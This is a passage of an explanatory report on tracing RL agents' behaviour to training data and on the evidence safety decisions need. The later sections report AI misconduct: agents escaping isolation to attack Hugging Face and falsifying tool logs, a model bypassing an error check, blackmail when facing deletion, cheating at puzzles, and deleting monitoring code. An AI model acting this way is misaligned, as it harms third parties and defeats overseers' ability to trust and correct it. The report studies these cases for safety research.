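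Hu and colleagues used the action target to study a simulated car as it learned to slow down behind another vehicle. Early in training, the top records were those in which slowing down had a positive advantage or another action had a negative one, regardless of the traffic. Later, the top records came mostly from similar situations, with a vehicle close ahead. Once the car had nearly finished learning, most scores were close to zero and the ranking was largely noise.

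With the return target, the lowest-scoring records tended to have inaccurate advantages. In FrozenLake, for example, some had a positive advantage for a step away from the goal. The researchers removed records with negative scores and repeated the round from the same starting policy. This usually raised the return, while removing a similar number of random records usually lowered it.

They then filtered the batch in every round of training. Across six simulated environments, the filtered agents needed 20% to 67% fewer rounds to match ordinary PPO, while random filtering did worse than ordinary PPO. For each environment, the researchers tried several values for the share of negative records to drop and chose one, so these gains may be somewhat overstated. They also trained a 2.7-billion-parameter language model to write less toxic text. Filtering removed about half of the data, cut the time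 per round from 88 to 45 seconds, and made training about four times as fast overall.

The return target is computed from the same batch of records that it is used to score. At the start of a round, the policy part of PPO's gradient for record $i$ is $g_i=\hat A_i\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_i\mid s_i)$, and the gradient of the return target is the average of these, $\bar g$. The filter uses only the parameters at the start of the round, so a record's score is essentially $g_i\cdot\bar g$, which is negative when its gradient opposes the batch average.

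Suppose four rollouts affect only the probability of a refund. Three have inflated advantages and each pushes it up by 1, while the accurate fourth pushes it down by 1. The average push is +0.5, so the scores are +0.5 three times and −0.5 once, and the filter removes the accurate rollout. Hu and colleagues reply that the average is reliable enough as long as PPO is improving the policy overall. Their results fit this, because filtering also failed to help in a driving round where ordinary PPO made the policy worse.

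### I-PPO

I-PPO, the method in *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (Shu, Zhang and Hullman, 2026), takes its target from outside the batch. It computes the gradient of the ordinary fine-tuning loss on a validation set of worked solutions that people prefer, then scores each rollout by the dot product of this gradient with the gradient of the rollout's PPO loss. It discards rollouts with negative scores and weights the rest in proportion to their scores.

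The researchers tested I-PPO on mathematics, physics and everyday reasoning with five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They report a statistically significant improvement in 36 of 45 combinations of model, dataset and measure. For Llama 3 8B on school mathematics, 56% of sampled answers were correct with PPO and 68% with I-PPO. With a majority vote over eight samples, accuracy rose less, from 71% to 75%. In an experiment with a 1-billion-parameter model, discarding a random half of the rollouts did worse than I-PPO. Some of the gain could come from the validation solutions themselves, since they guide I-PPO's updates but not plain PPO's.

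Shu and colleagues also used GPT-4o to look for bad reasoning behind correct answers. Among Llama 3 8B's correct mathematics answers, 27% of those with negative scores skipped essential steps, compared with 11% of those with positive scores. False intermediate steps were also more common in the negatively scored answers (2.1% compared with 0.8%). The scores therefore contain some information about reasoning quality that a reward for the final answer lacks. But the validation solutions spell out their steps, so an answer that skips steps may score low because it is unlike them.

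The paper uses PPO instead of GRPO because removing a rollout under GRPO changes the advantages of the others in its group, which makes one rollout's contribution hard to isolate. This limits the method's use for language-model agents, since many are trained with GRPO.

### Why better training does not validate an explanation

Both studies show that influence scores can select useful training data, but this does not establish that a high-scoring rollout explains a behaviour. Filtering can work even when many individual scores are wrong. Suppose a batch has 500 helpful records, each adding 1 to the return, and 500 harmful ones, each subtracting 1. If the scores have the right sign for 60% of each group, removing every record with a negative score removes 300 harmful records and 200 helpful ones. This raises the total effect from 0 to +100, even though two in five of the removed records were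 helpful.

Hu and colleagues' results also suggest that the signs of the scores are not reliable enough for individual explanations. In LunarLander, the agent needed 28% fewer rounds on average to reach given levels of performance when an eighth of the negative-scoring records were dropped, but only 9% fewer when all of them were dropped. The researchers suggest that the effects of records do not add up, because removing some records can change whether the others help or hurt.

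Quite different selection rules can also produce similar improvements. In FrozenLake, dropping records whose advantages had the wrong sign worked nearly as well as using influence scores. That rule failed in a larger maze, so it does not replace the scores in general. When two rules work equally well, an investigator cannot tell from the improvement which one identifies the causes of a behaviour.

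The scores also cover only one round. If refunds became common in round 10 and the investigator has only the batch from round 500, that batch doesn't contain the rollouts that taught the habit, and its scores may be mostly noise, as they were for the car that had learned to slow down. Even scores from round 10 would leave out how the early refunds changed later rollouts, an effect that the re-collection counterfactual includes. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework "lacks a clear counterfactual interpretation".

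Testing an explanation requires a behaviour whose source is known. The attribution method must identify that source better than simple rankings that use no information about the behaviour.

### A planted word

Nautiyal built such a test in October 2026 and released the code as BehaviorTrace. The planted behaviour was for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to answer prompts containing the made-up word "frobnitz" with another made-up word, "QZXBT". Brief supervised fine-tuning on ten examples first gave the model a tendency to do this. GRPO then ran for 1,000 steps with 16 rollouts per step. During the first 200 steps, half of the rollouts were eligible for a reward bonus of 8 if they contained QZXBT. An attribution method should find the rollouts that received the bonus.

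Retraining without the rewarded rollouts showed that those rollouts had strengthened the behaviour. Nautiyal measured the behaviour on 20 prompts that contained "frobnitz" but did not ask for QZXBT.

| Random seed | Fall in the behaviour after removing rewarded rollouts | Fall after removing as many random rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.00 |

The falls amount to seven, three and six prompts out of 20. On seed 0, the model still produced the word on about 65% of prompts after the removal, because the supervised examples had already taught it part of the behaviour.

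These results come from an earlier, closely matched setup in which the bonus applied throughout training, not just in the first 200 steps. Nautiyal ran these experiments before adding checks that each run had started afresh and processed all its rollouts. Nautiyal does not specify whether the retrained models generated new rollouts or reused the old ones, so the falls could be either replay or re-collection effects. Still, the contrast with random removal is good evidence that there was a real cause to find.

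### Gradient size

In the first attribution test, all the rollouts in a training step shared one gradient. Each method ranked the rollouts, and Nautiyal checked what share of the top n had received the bonus, where n was the total number of rollouts that had received it.

| Method | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity with the behaviour's gradient | 0.404 | 0.383 | 0.421 |
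| A simplified version of TRAK | 0.399 | 0.384 | 0.415 |
| TracIn with checkpoints | 0.402 | 0.392 | 0.413 |
| Gradient size alone | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Expected by chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |

Ranking by gradient size, which uses no information about QZXBT, beat all three targeted methods on two seeds. The table therefore doesn't show a clear success, even though every method above the last two rows did at least four times as well as chance.

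This happens because of how GRPO calculates advantages. Suppose all four rollouts in a group contain QZXBT and would have a reward of 0 without the bonus. Their rewards would then be equal, so their advantages would be zero and the group would contribute nothing to the gradient. If two of the four are eligible for the bonus, the rewards are 8, 8, 0 and 0. The mean and the standard deviation are both 4, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, and the group now produces an update. The bonus therefore tends to create large gradients in the steps that contain the rewarded rollouts. A ranking by size finds those steps, and would do the same for any other word that was rewarded in only some rollouts.

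The same problem could mislead someone investigating the refund agent. If simulated customers disagree about refunds but always accept a status report, the groups with refunds will have large gradients and the others will have none. A method could rank the refund rollouts highly only because their rewards varied.

Nautiyal then looked only at early steps with a non-zero gradient, where 43% to 47% of rollouts had received the bonus. Every method, including random ranking, scored within about 0.03 of that share. Picking rollouts at random from those steps would therefore have beaten the best score in the table for each seed. The targeted methods had identified roughly when training happened, but not which rollouts taught the behaviour.

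Much of this failure was unavoidable, because rollouts that share a gradient must receive the same score. Even a perfect ranking of the steps would have reached only 0.55 to 0.58. The comparison also included a simple version of the local approach, which scored zero because it selected a late window of rollouts, after the bonus had ended. This shows that the approach can fail if it looks in the wrong window, but it does not test the gradient scores of Hu and colleagues.

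### Fluency

To compare individual rollouts, Nautiyal computed a separate gradient for each. The original rollouts were no longer available because the training logs stored only their hashes (short codes computed from the text), so Nautiyal generated new ones with the model saved at step 100. Nautiyal then tested whether each method ranked a rollout containing QZXBT above one from the same group without it. A result of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The test measures whether a method finds rollouts that show the behaviour, which is easier to check than whether it finds the rollouts that taught it.

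By step 100, between 82% and 93% of the model's responses contained QZXBT. The few without it were unusual for this model, so their tokens had low probabilities. Ranking responses by fluency, meaning the average log-probability of their tokens, could therefore separate those with QZXBT from those without it, without using any gradient. On seed 2, fluency scored 0.724 and gradient size scored 0.721. The best directional method, which compares gradients with the behaviour's gradient, scored 0.669. Fluency did at least as well as every gradient method that Nautiyal tested on the same samples.

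An agent that gives refunds in 90% of conversations creates the same difficulty. Replies with a refund are more typical of this agent than replies without one, so a score that only measures how typical a reply is will appear to detect refunds, even if it contains no information about where the behaviour came from.

Nautiyal removed the part of each score that fluency could predict linearly within a group. The target was also built to cancel fluency, by taking the gradient of a sentence with QZXBT and subtracting that of the same sentence with a neutral word. The results, with 95% intervals, were these:

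| Ranking | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By gradient direction | 0.486 (0.415–0.570) | 0.624 (0.548–0.700) | 0.629 (0.573–0.688) |
| By gradient size | 0.726 (0.655–0.787) | 0.524 (0.428–0.615) | 0.737 (0.684–0.789) |

Direction was no better than chance on seed 0, and gradient size was no better than chance on seed 1. No seed met the standard for success that Nautiyal had set before the experiment, which required direction to beat both chance and gradient size with a sufficiently narrow interval.

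### Different seeds and new samples

In seed 1, the score for gradient direction fell from 0.624 to 0.526 on a new set of responses from the same saved model, and its interval then included 0.5. A researcher who had run only seed 1 would probably have reported from the first set that gradient direction identifies the behaviour, and the second set would have changed that conclusion.

The first interval did not reflect this because it came from repeatedly resampling the groups that the model had already generated. It shows how much the result depends on which of those groups were included, but it leaves out variation from generating new outputs or repeating the training, both of which can matter. Even the strength of the planted behaviour varied widely under identical settings, with the final models producing QZXBT on 20, 8 and 14 of the 20 test prompts.

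Nautiyal had only two sets of samples for some models, and so could not separate variation between samples from variation between training runs. The experiment also does not rule out a weak signal in gradient direction that these samples were too few to detect consistently.

### A signal at the level of tokens

One pattern did hold on all three seeds. Nautiyal compared the gradient of the QZXBT tokens alone with two targets. The in-context target used QZXBT where it appeared in the model's own responses, and the constructed target put the word at the start of a reply.

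| Seed | Cosine with in-context target | Cosine with constructed target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.230 | −0.027 |
| 1 | +0.114 | +0.002 |
| 2 | +0.295 | −0.111 |

The constructed target fails because a network's gradient depends on the text before a token as well as on the token itself. Building the refund agent's target from a refund call alone would be the same mistake, because the agent's real refunds follow a customer's complaint and a search of its memory.

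Whole-response scores probably miss this signal because it is diluted. In a 200-token response, the few tokens that make up QZXBT contribute only a small part of the gradient, and the rest reflects whatever else the model wrote. Scoring short spans could avoid this. However, some alignment is unsurprising when both gradients come from producing the same word in similar responses, and the experiment did not use token scores to find the rollouts that had received the bonus. Nautiyal calls the result a lead rather than a validated method. The model also uses the same parameters to read and write a word, which may make the signal stronger for a single unusual word than for a behaviour spread over many sentences.

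### The checklist and the limits of the experiment

Nautiyal turns these problems into six checks for anyone evaluating attribution in reinforcement learning.

| Check | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Compare with a ranking by gradient size alone | The method finds large updates and not the behaviour |
| Calculate the best possible score as well as chance | Shared gradients make success impossible |
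| Confirm that the stored gradient covers the relevant parameters | The signal is missing from the data |
| Build the target where the behaviour occurs | The target describes a different context |
| Compare with fluency and control for it | The method finds typical responses |
| Repeat with several seeds and new samples | The result depends on one run |

The third check comes from a mistake in an earlier version of the experiment, which stored only the first 65,536 parameters of the gradient. These covered about 43 entries in the model's table of tokens but not the entry for the trigger, so the scores would have been meaningless however good the attribution method was. The corrected version uses a form of random projection that covers the whole gradient.

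The evidence comes from one author, one 1.5-billion-parameter model and one planted word. Supervised examples started the habit, so the experiment only covers rollouts that strengthened it. The tests on individual rollouts used regenerated text from a single point in training and only one attribution method, based on cosine similarity. Nautiyal tested neither an influence function with EK-FAC nor RL-IF, which follows a record's effect through later rounds.

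A text search for QZXBT, combined with the reward, would have nearly solved the planted task. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about cases where the cause does not look like the behaviour, which is where attribution is most useful. Sycophancy learned from preference pairs that contained no sycophancy would be harder still to trace, because no small set of examples seemed to be responsible for it.

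### Agents trained on a fixed log

The problem is easier in offline reinforcement learning. The agent learns from recorded trajectories and collects no data of its own, so the replay and re-collection counterfactuals are the same.

In *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) attribute an offline agent's decisions to groups of trajectories. A neural network turns each trajectory into a list of numbers, and a clustering algorithm groups trajectories with similar lists. In their experiments this produced eight or ten clusters, some with recognisable themes such as falling into lava or refilling a submarine's oxygen. They then retrain the agent once for each cluster, leaving out that cluster and keeping the other training conditions the same. To explain an action, they check what each retrained agent would do in the same situation and select the cluster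 whose removal changed the action most. If several tie, they choose the one whose removal changes the dataset least.

This method relies on actual retraining, which is practical because there are few clusters and the datasets are small, from 60 trajectories in a grid world to 1,000 for a simulated runner. But the rule as written always selects one cluster, even if all of them tie at zero because removing any one leaves the action unchanged. This can happen when two clusters each contain enough evidence to teach the action. An investigator should therefore check that removing the selected cluster changed the action before accepting the explanation.

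Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024), in *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, could only partly reproduce the main claims. Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025), in *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, object that a long trajectory may contain several behaviours, and propose attributing actions to shorter segments. *Know your Trajectory* (2025) notes that the trajectory clusters can be hard to interpret.

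*D'BEAST* (Irfan, Khatim and Arief, November 2026) made attribution exact for a simulated car by using a very simple learner. The car's policy is a table with one Q-value for each combination of situation and action. The researchers logged every update, so they could change part of the log and recompute the table exactly. They compared the original table with one that left out all updates from bad experiences, such as collisions or leaving the road, and another that kept those updates but removed the penalties.

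On a route with four junctions, a parked vehicle and a pedestrian, the original car reached the goal from 33 of 40 starting positions, while neither altered version reached it from any. Bad experiences made up 22% of the updates in this stage, and the researchers did not test removing the same number of ordinary updates, so some of the first version's failures could come from losing data. Lost data cannot explain the second version's failures, because that version kept every update. In three of the six training stages, though, the alterations made almost no difference.

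The researchers also explained 47 decisions, each made shortly before one of the altered cars failed. In 46 of them, removing or neutralising a small group of bad experiences (median size one) made the original agent choose the failing car's action. In one case, the original agent braked and steered left instead of accelerating straight ahead, because accelerating there in training episode 435 had taken it off the road.

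| Change to the log | Advantage of braking left over accelerating straight |
|---|---|
| None | +6.14 |
| Remove the penalty from episode 435's road departure | +0.48 |
| Remove that experience completely | −1.49 |

The car would still have braked without the penalty, but not without the experience. This explains precisely why it chose one action over another. Removing the same number of unrelated bad experiences changed none of the 47 decisions. But many of the car's choices on the full route were nearly tied, which makes it easier for one experience to reverse them.

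This result comes from replaying a log that the agent had largely generated itself, with help from a rule-based teacher. If the car had not left the road in episode 435, it might have driven differently in episode 436, but Irfan and colleagues do not model that change. Their exact calculation also depends on the table, and a neural network would require approximate scores. They suggest using tabular agents to test such approximations, since the right answer is known.

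### What remains untested at frontier scale

The largest model in these experiments had 8 billion parameters, and the study that used it selected data to improve performance, not to trace a behaviour to its source. The language models also wrote single responses, whereas an agent's rollout can include dozens of tool calls. One reward may apply to all of them, so the part that taught a habit could contribute an even smaller fraction of the gradient than QZXBT did.

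A convincing test on a large agent would plant a habit that isn't marked by a distinctive word, such as giving refunds to simulated customers who mention a long wait. It would then retrain without the rollouts that an attribution method selected, let the altered agent generate new ones, and compare the result with removing rollouts at random and by gradient size. Including the original run, this would take four runs per seed, or twelve for three seeds. At the 147,000 GPU-hours that Lambert reports for DeepSeek R1's reinforcement learning, twelve complete runs would take about 1.8 million GPU-hours, nearly two-thirds of what pretraining its base model took. Starting each run from a checkpoint just before the habit appeared would take less compute, but only if the developer had saved one. The developer would also need the text, rewards and groups of the original rollouts, including those from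 before anyone noticed the behaviour.

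## What must an explanation satisfy before a safety decision can rest on it?

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which each AI agent has to break into a piece of software using one specified flaw. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Roughly 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation by two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how much investigators can explain from extensive records without experimenting on the model responsible.

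### What METR could establish

The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full written reasoning. To check for gaps, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that sent each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages, and that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of those agents' activity on the message board.

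ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks cannot be solved in the intended way. Many of the agents that began communicating had such tasks, and they looked for ways to cheat. They believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. METR infers that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. In fact, OpenAI's version of the test did not check how agents obtained their answers.

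To study motives, the investigators had a language model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. When it had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%.

METR cautions that the investigators did not have time to check the classifications behind these figures in detail, and that they found the two leading motives hard to tell apart. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did the classifying, was also one of the two models that took part in the attack, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. Other estimates depended on definitions. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, but looser criteria had earlier given about 50%.

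The investigation partly answered one of the three questions inside "why did it do that?", the one about context. It identified what the agents had read, what they believed and what they wrote before acting, although written reasoning can omit the real cause. None of the investigation's seven questions covered the computation inside the network, and how the behaviour arose in training was explicitly out of scope. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents, which could explain why they followed requests on the message board, but the investigators did not test this.

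The unanswered question about training affects what OpenAI should do. If impossible tasks were the main cause, removing them from the test would greatly reduce the risk. But if training had taught the agents to follow instructions from any other agent, the same problem could appear in ordinary work, where every task is possible.

### State what would have been different

A causal explanation needs a specific alternative to compare the event with. "The agents attacked because they wanted to understand the scorer" could mean they would have stopped if someone had told them only the final answer counted. It could also mean they would have chosen another target if Hugging Face had held no information about scoring. Either claim could be true without the other, so they need different experiments.

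For claims about training, the investigator must specify what to remove, what happens to later data and which behaviour to measure, as Rege recommends. Rege also defines what is removed as one event in the training run rather than a piece of text. If the same refund dialogue appears at step 50 and step 900, the two uses are separate possible causes, because the agent had changed by step 900. An explanation that names only the dialogue doesn't specify whether the claim covers one use or both.

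### Keep enough to run the comparison

To repeat an agent's decision, an investigator needs at least the message history and a snapshot of the files the agent was working with, according to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post about investigating why models take harmful actions. These may not be enough if the agent used outside services, since a website or database may have changed. The post suggests that a language model could simulate the services' replies, but the rerun would then depend on how realistic the simulation was, so a complete log of the original tool results is much better.

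To test a claim about training, the developer also has to keep the rollouts with their rewards and groupings, a checkpoint from before the behaviour appeared, and the random seeds. The developer can then remove some of the rollouts and retrain from the checkpoint instead of from the beginning. Reusing the seeds lets the developer compare two runs that differ only in the removed data, at least until the altered agent starts to generate different rollouts.

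Investigators also need to be able to run the model. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were copies of an internal research model. After the attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model and withdrew researchers' access. This was a reasonable way to contain a dangerous model, but it prevented investigators from changing the instructions to see whether the behaviour disappeared. Controlled access would allow those tests without returning the model to general use.

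The agent must also be unable to tamper with the records. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which agents had falsified the record of some tool calls. The cases it detected were small and obvious, but it could not rule out subtler ones. Tool logs are therefore better evidence if a separate system records them.

### Change the suspected cause

Reading an agent's reasoning is a good way to come up with an explanation, but testing that explanation requires an intervention. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes such a test with Kimi K2 Thinking, a language model that was asked to add an automatic error check to some code and then save a file. The code already had many errors, so the check blocked the save. In 13% of runs, the model bypassed the check instead of fixing the errors, and its reasoning often mentioned how much work the fixes would take.

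The researchers considered two explanations. If the model was avoiding work, it should get around the check less often when there were fewer errors, and it did. If it mistakenly thought it should leave the errors alone, it should sometimes give that advice when asked about the same situation in the third person, but it never did. The results support the first explanation.

To test whether the model was trying to deceive its developer, the researchers also let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. It did not choose a narrower review more often after getting around the check. They treat this as weak evidence, because the model might have recognised the test or misunderstood the choice.

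Interventions can also show that an alarming interpretation is wrong, or at least incomplete. The post describes an experiment by Hopman and others in which Claude Opus 4.1 faced deletion and blackmailed a person in 86% of runs. One sentence in the prompt told the model to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Without that sentence, the rate fell to 18%. Most of the blackmail in that setting therefore depended on the prompt, but a reader who saw only the model's actions could easily have attributed it to a built-in drive to survive.

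### Compare with a simple alternative

An explanation should also predict the behaviour better than a rule that ignores the supposed cause. For parts of a trajectory, one such rule is to pick the last component before the action. For training data, such rules include random removal, keyword search, gradient size and fluency. In the planted-word experiment, gradient size and fluency matched or beat targeted methods.

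An explanation based on a motive also needs a comparison. An interest in the scorer appeared in 97 of 100 agents that joined the attack, but this would not explain why they joined if it was equally common among agents that stayed out. That comparison would have been difficult because, of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined, leaving only about 50 others. The finding about the scorer describes what the group was trying to do, but it is much less informative about what would make an individual agent refuse.

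### Repeat the experiment

One altered training run can't establish a cause, because its result might differ from the original run's by chance. In Nautiyal's experiment, three runs with identical settings produced the planted word on 100%, 40% and 70% of test prompts (a standard deviation of 30 percentage points).

Suppose an investigator wants to know whether removing some rollouts lowers the rate of a behaviour by 0.3, for instance from 70% to 40%. One set of runs keeps the rollouts and the other leaves them out. With a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in both sets and a true difference of $\delta$, the number of runs needed in each set is approximately

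$$n=\frac{2\sigma^2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{\delta^2}$$

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference of this size. With $\sigma=\delta=0.3$, the formula gives $2\times 7.85=15.7$, or 16 runs in each set. A standard t-test needs 17 because it accounts for estimating the standard deviation.

The assumed standard deviation matters a great deal, and three runs are too few to measure it well. If the results are roughly normally distributed, they are consistent with a true standard deviation anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.5, the maximum for a rate between 0 and 1. The table gives the approximate number of runs per set.

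| Difference to detect | Standard deviation 0.15 | Standard deviation 0.3 | Standard deviation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 | 16 | 44 |
| 0.2 | 9 | 36 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 36 | 142 | 393 |

Lambert puts DeepSeek R1's reinforcement learning at 147,000 GPU-hours, so 32 full runs would take 4.7 million GPU-hours, about 1.7 times the compute used to pretrain its base model. Using more test prompts would not help much, because most of the variation is between the trained models. Testing several suspect batches of rollouts increases the number of runs needed. If ten harmless batches are each tested with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of wrongly blaming at least one is about 40%, assuming the tests are independent. Cutting the rate to 0.5% per batch to allow for this raises the requirement from 16 runs to 27.

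Pairing runs by random seed may considerably reduce the number of runs needed. In Nautiyal's earlier, closely matched setup, the drops after removing the rewarded rollouts had a standard deviation of 0.10 across the three seeds. If that were typical, about four pairs of runs would be enough to detect a difference of 0.3. Three pairs are too few to estimate the standard deviation reliably, and the altered and original runs may soon diverge when each generates its own rollouts. But pairing could reduce the number of runs enough to justify keeping the seeds.

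A report of such a test should give the result of every run, including failed runs, and an interval that reflects variation between training runs. It should also state what result would count against the explanation, preferably in a plan written before the experiment. Without such a plan, an investigator who tries several measures can report the one that agrees with the cause they favour.

### Smaller models and shorter training

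Few developers will pay for 32 full runs of a frontier model, so developers may use a cheaper substitute. One option is to have small models search the agent's log for the relevant step, as Liu and colleagues did. But several small models can pick the same wrong step if they share a weakness. Their agreement also doesn't show that the original agent would have acted differently without that step.

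Another option is to train some small models on the suspected data and others on comparison data. If only those trained on the suspected data acquire the behaviour, that shows the data can produce it, but not that the large model learned it from that data. The large model may have learned it earlier from something else. Influential texts also change with model size, which suggests that the large model may generalise differently. If none of the small models acquire the behaviour, the suspected data could still be its source in the large model, because a small model may be unable to learn it at all.

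Developers could strengthen this evidence by repeating the experiment at several model sizes. If the effect stays steady or grows from 1 billion to 8 billion to 30 billion parameters, it is more plausible that it will also appear at the next size. If the effect changes sign, the small models are a poor guide to larger ones. Developers would still need some full-size tests to learn how often such predictions are right.

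Partial retraining keeps the original model but repeats only part of its training. In the DeepSeek R1 example, restarting from a checkpoint and repeating a tenth of the run 32 times takes about 470,000 GPU-hours, about a sixth of the pretraining compute. Rege treats attribution over a limited window as an approximation to the full effect and bounds the error. The approximation can fail when an early change has consequences only after the window ends.

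The test also cannot explain a habit that the agent had learned by the checkpoint. All the repetitions start from the same network, so they may vary less than complete runs would. They are well suited to explaining how this agent developed after the checkpoint, but less suited to predicting what would happen if the developer trained a new agent from scratch.

### Give outside examiners enough access

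OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. This set could show how the attack happened but not how common it was among the agents on the message board, because it left out agents that showed none of those signs. OpenAI later supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by whether an agent had used the main message board. METR says it significantly expanded and revised its report after receiving more data.

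The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had to request data on OpenAI's systems because they could not access it directly. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR says it withheld nothing else important to the conclusions without noting this in the text. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at roughly $400,000. It also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its decisions about the text.

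Anthropic has since agreed to broader terms for an investigation of its own agents' cybersecurity incidents. METR will have eight weeks, with an option to extend, and access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which can show how often the agents behaved similarly when nothing went wrong. Employees may share confidential information with the investigators. An examiner testing a claim about training would need still more, including the model's weights, its training data and enough computing power to repeat part of the training.

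### How much proof each use needs

Using an explanation to choose which training data to inspect requires the least evidence, because a wrong lead only wastes time. An influence ranking is good enough for this if it finds useful examples more often than keyword search or random selection.

To choose a repair, a developer also needs to know why the model acted as it did. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a model that deletes code used to monitor it. If the model was only trying to make the program faster, a simple filter that requires human approval for deletions would probably solve the problem. If it was trying to avoid oversight, it might find a way around the filter, so the developer would need stronger and more expensive controls. The developer should at least test both explanations by changing the situation, then test the chosen repair on cases not used to design it.

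Responsibility concerns a single event rather than an average. Suppose an operator left a note in the refund agent's memory, and in experiments the agent gives a refund in 80% of conversations with the note and 5% without it. Then at least 94% of the refunds given with the note (75 of every 80) would not have happened without it, which makes a strong case for holding the operator partly responsible for a particular refund.

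If the refund rate without the note is 60%, the note still has a clear effect, but it explains far fewer of the refunds. Of 100 conversations with the note, between 20 and 40 would have had a refund only because of it. The note was therefore necessary for 25% to 50% of the 80 refunds, and the agent might well have given any one of them anyway. Even a well-established average effect can leave responsibility for a single decision uncertain. A fair account of responsibility would also consider who had the chance to prevent the refund, which no attribution score measures.

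Approving deployment usually requires the most evidence, because a mistake can affect everyone who uses the system. A safety case is one way to organise this evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and researchers are now adapting them to frontier AI.

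A developer can partly choose how much a safety case depends on an explanation. For the refund agent, the developer might argue that it will no longer give unrequested refunds because the rollouts that taught the habit have been removed. That argument fails if the explanation is wrong or if other data taught the same habit. The developer could instead argue that the payment system rejects any refund the customer has not requested. This would hold whatever caused the habit, provided that the agent can't bypass the payment system or forge a request. Where such a control is available, it is a better basis for approval than a causal claim that nobody has tested by retraining.

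### What the EU AI Act asks for

The European Union's AI Act contains three duties related to explanation, but none requires evidence of this strength. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. These records would help with questions about context, but the article does not require developers to keep the rollouts, checkpoints and seeds that a retraining test needs.

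Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on a high-risk system's output, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful. The organisation using the system must explain the main elements of the decision and the system's role in it. A bank that rejected a loan application might have to tell the applicant how a credit score contributed, but it would not have to identify the training examples that shaped the score. An ordinary customer-service agent that handles refunds would probably not count as high-risk, so its customers would have no such right. The Act's rules for high-risk systems take effect in stages.

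The Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. A summary can show that a model was trained on a certain kind of source, which may help an outside investigator decide what to ask for. But it does not include the individual texts, so nobody can use it to calculate influence scores or retrain the model without a suspected document.

### Could testing replace explanation?

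A developer might reasonably object that this effort is unnecessary if tests show that the agent behaves well. Engineers often rely on components whose failures they can measure but not fully explain. Tests can also bound the failure rate more directly than any influence score can. If the repaired refund agent handles 3,000 varied conversations without giving an unrequested refund, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate in such conversations is below about 0.1%.

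At a rate of 0.1%, an agent that handles a million conversations a month would still give about a thousand unrequested refunds. The guarantee also covers only conversations like those in the test, and the rate could be much higher under other conditions. The Hugging Face attack arose among tens of thousands of agents running in parallel, many with impossible tasks, after some discovered a shared channel. Testing one agent at a time on solvable tasks could not have shown how they would behave together.

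*If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a smaller example, in which Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheated at puzzles. Changing the prompt did little to stop it, but most of the cheating disappeared when the model played against a human. Testing it only with a human opponent, or only without one, would have been misleading about the other case. The post also warns that a capable model with harmful aims could choose situations where its actions look like honest mistakes, and behave differently if it recognised a test.

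These problems affect explanations too, because investigators confirm an explanation by changing the supposed cause and testing how the agent behaves. A model that recognises tests could make both kinds of evaluation misleading. Ordinary testing may therefore be enough for a system with limited powers, stable working conditions and reliable external controls, and the money for 32 training runs would be better spent on more varied tests.

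An explanation is valuable when the developer has to predict behaviour in conditions the tests did not cover. If the refund agent gave refunds because its memory associated them with high scores, it might also give discounts or free upgrades once those have scored well. A test that counted only refunds would miss this. With the memory explanation, the developer knows to fill the memory with notes about other successful actions and check whether the agent repeats them for customers who have not asked for them.
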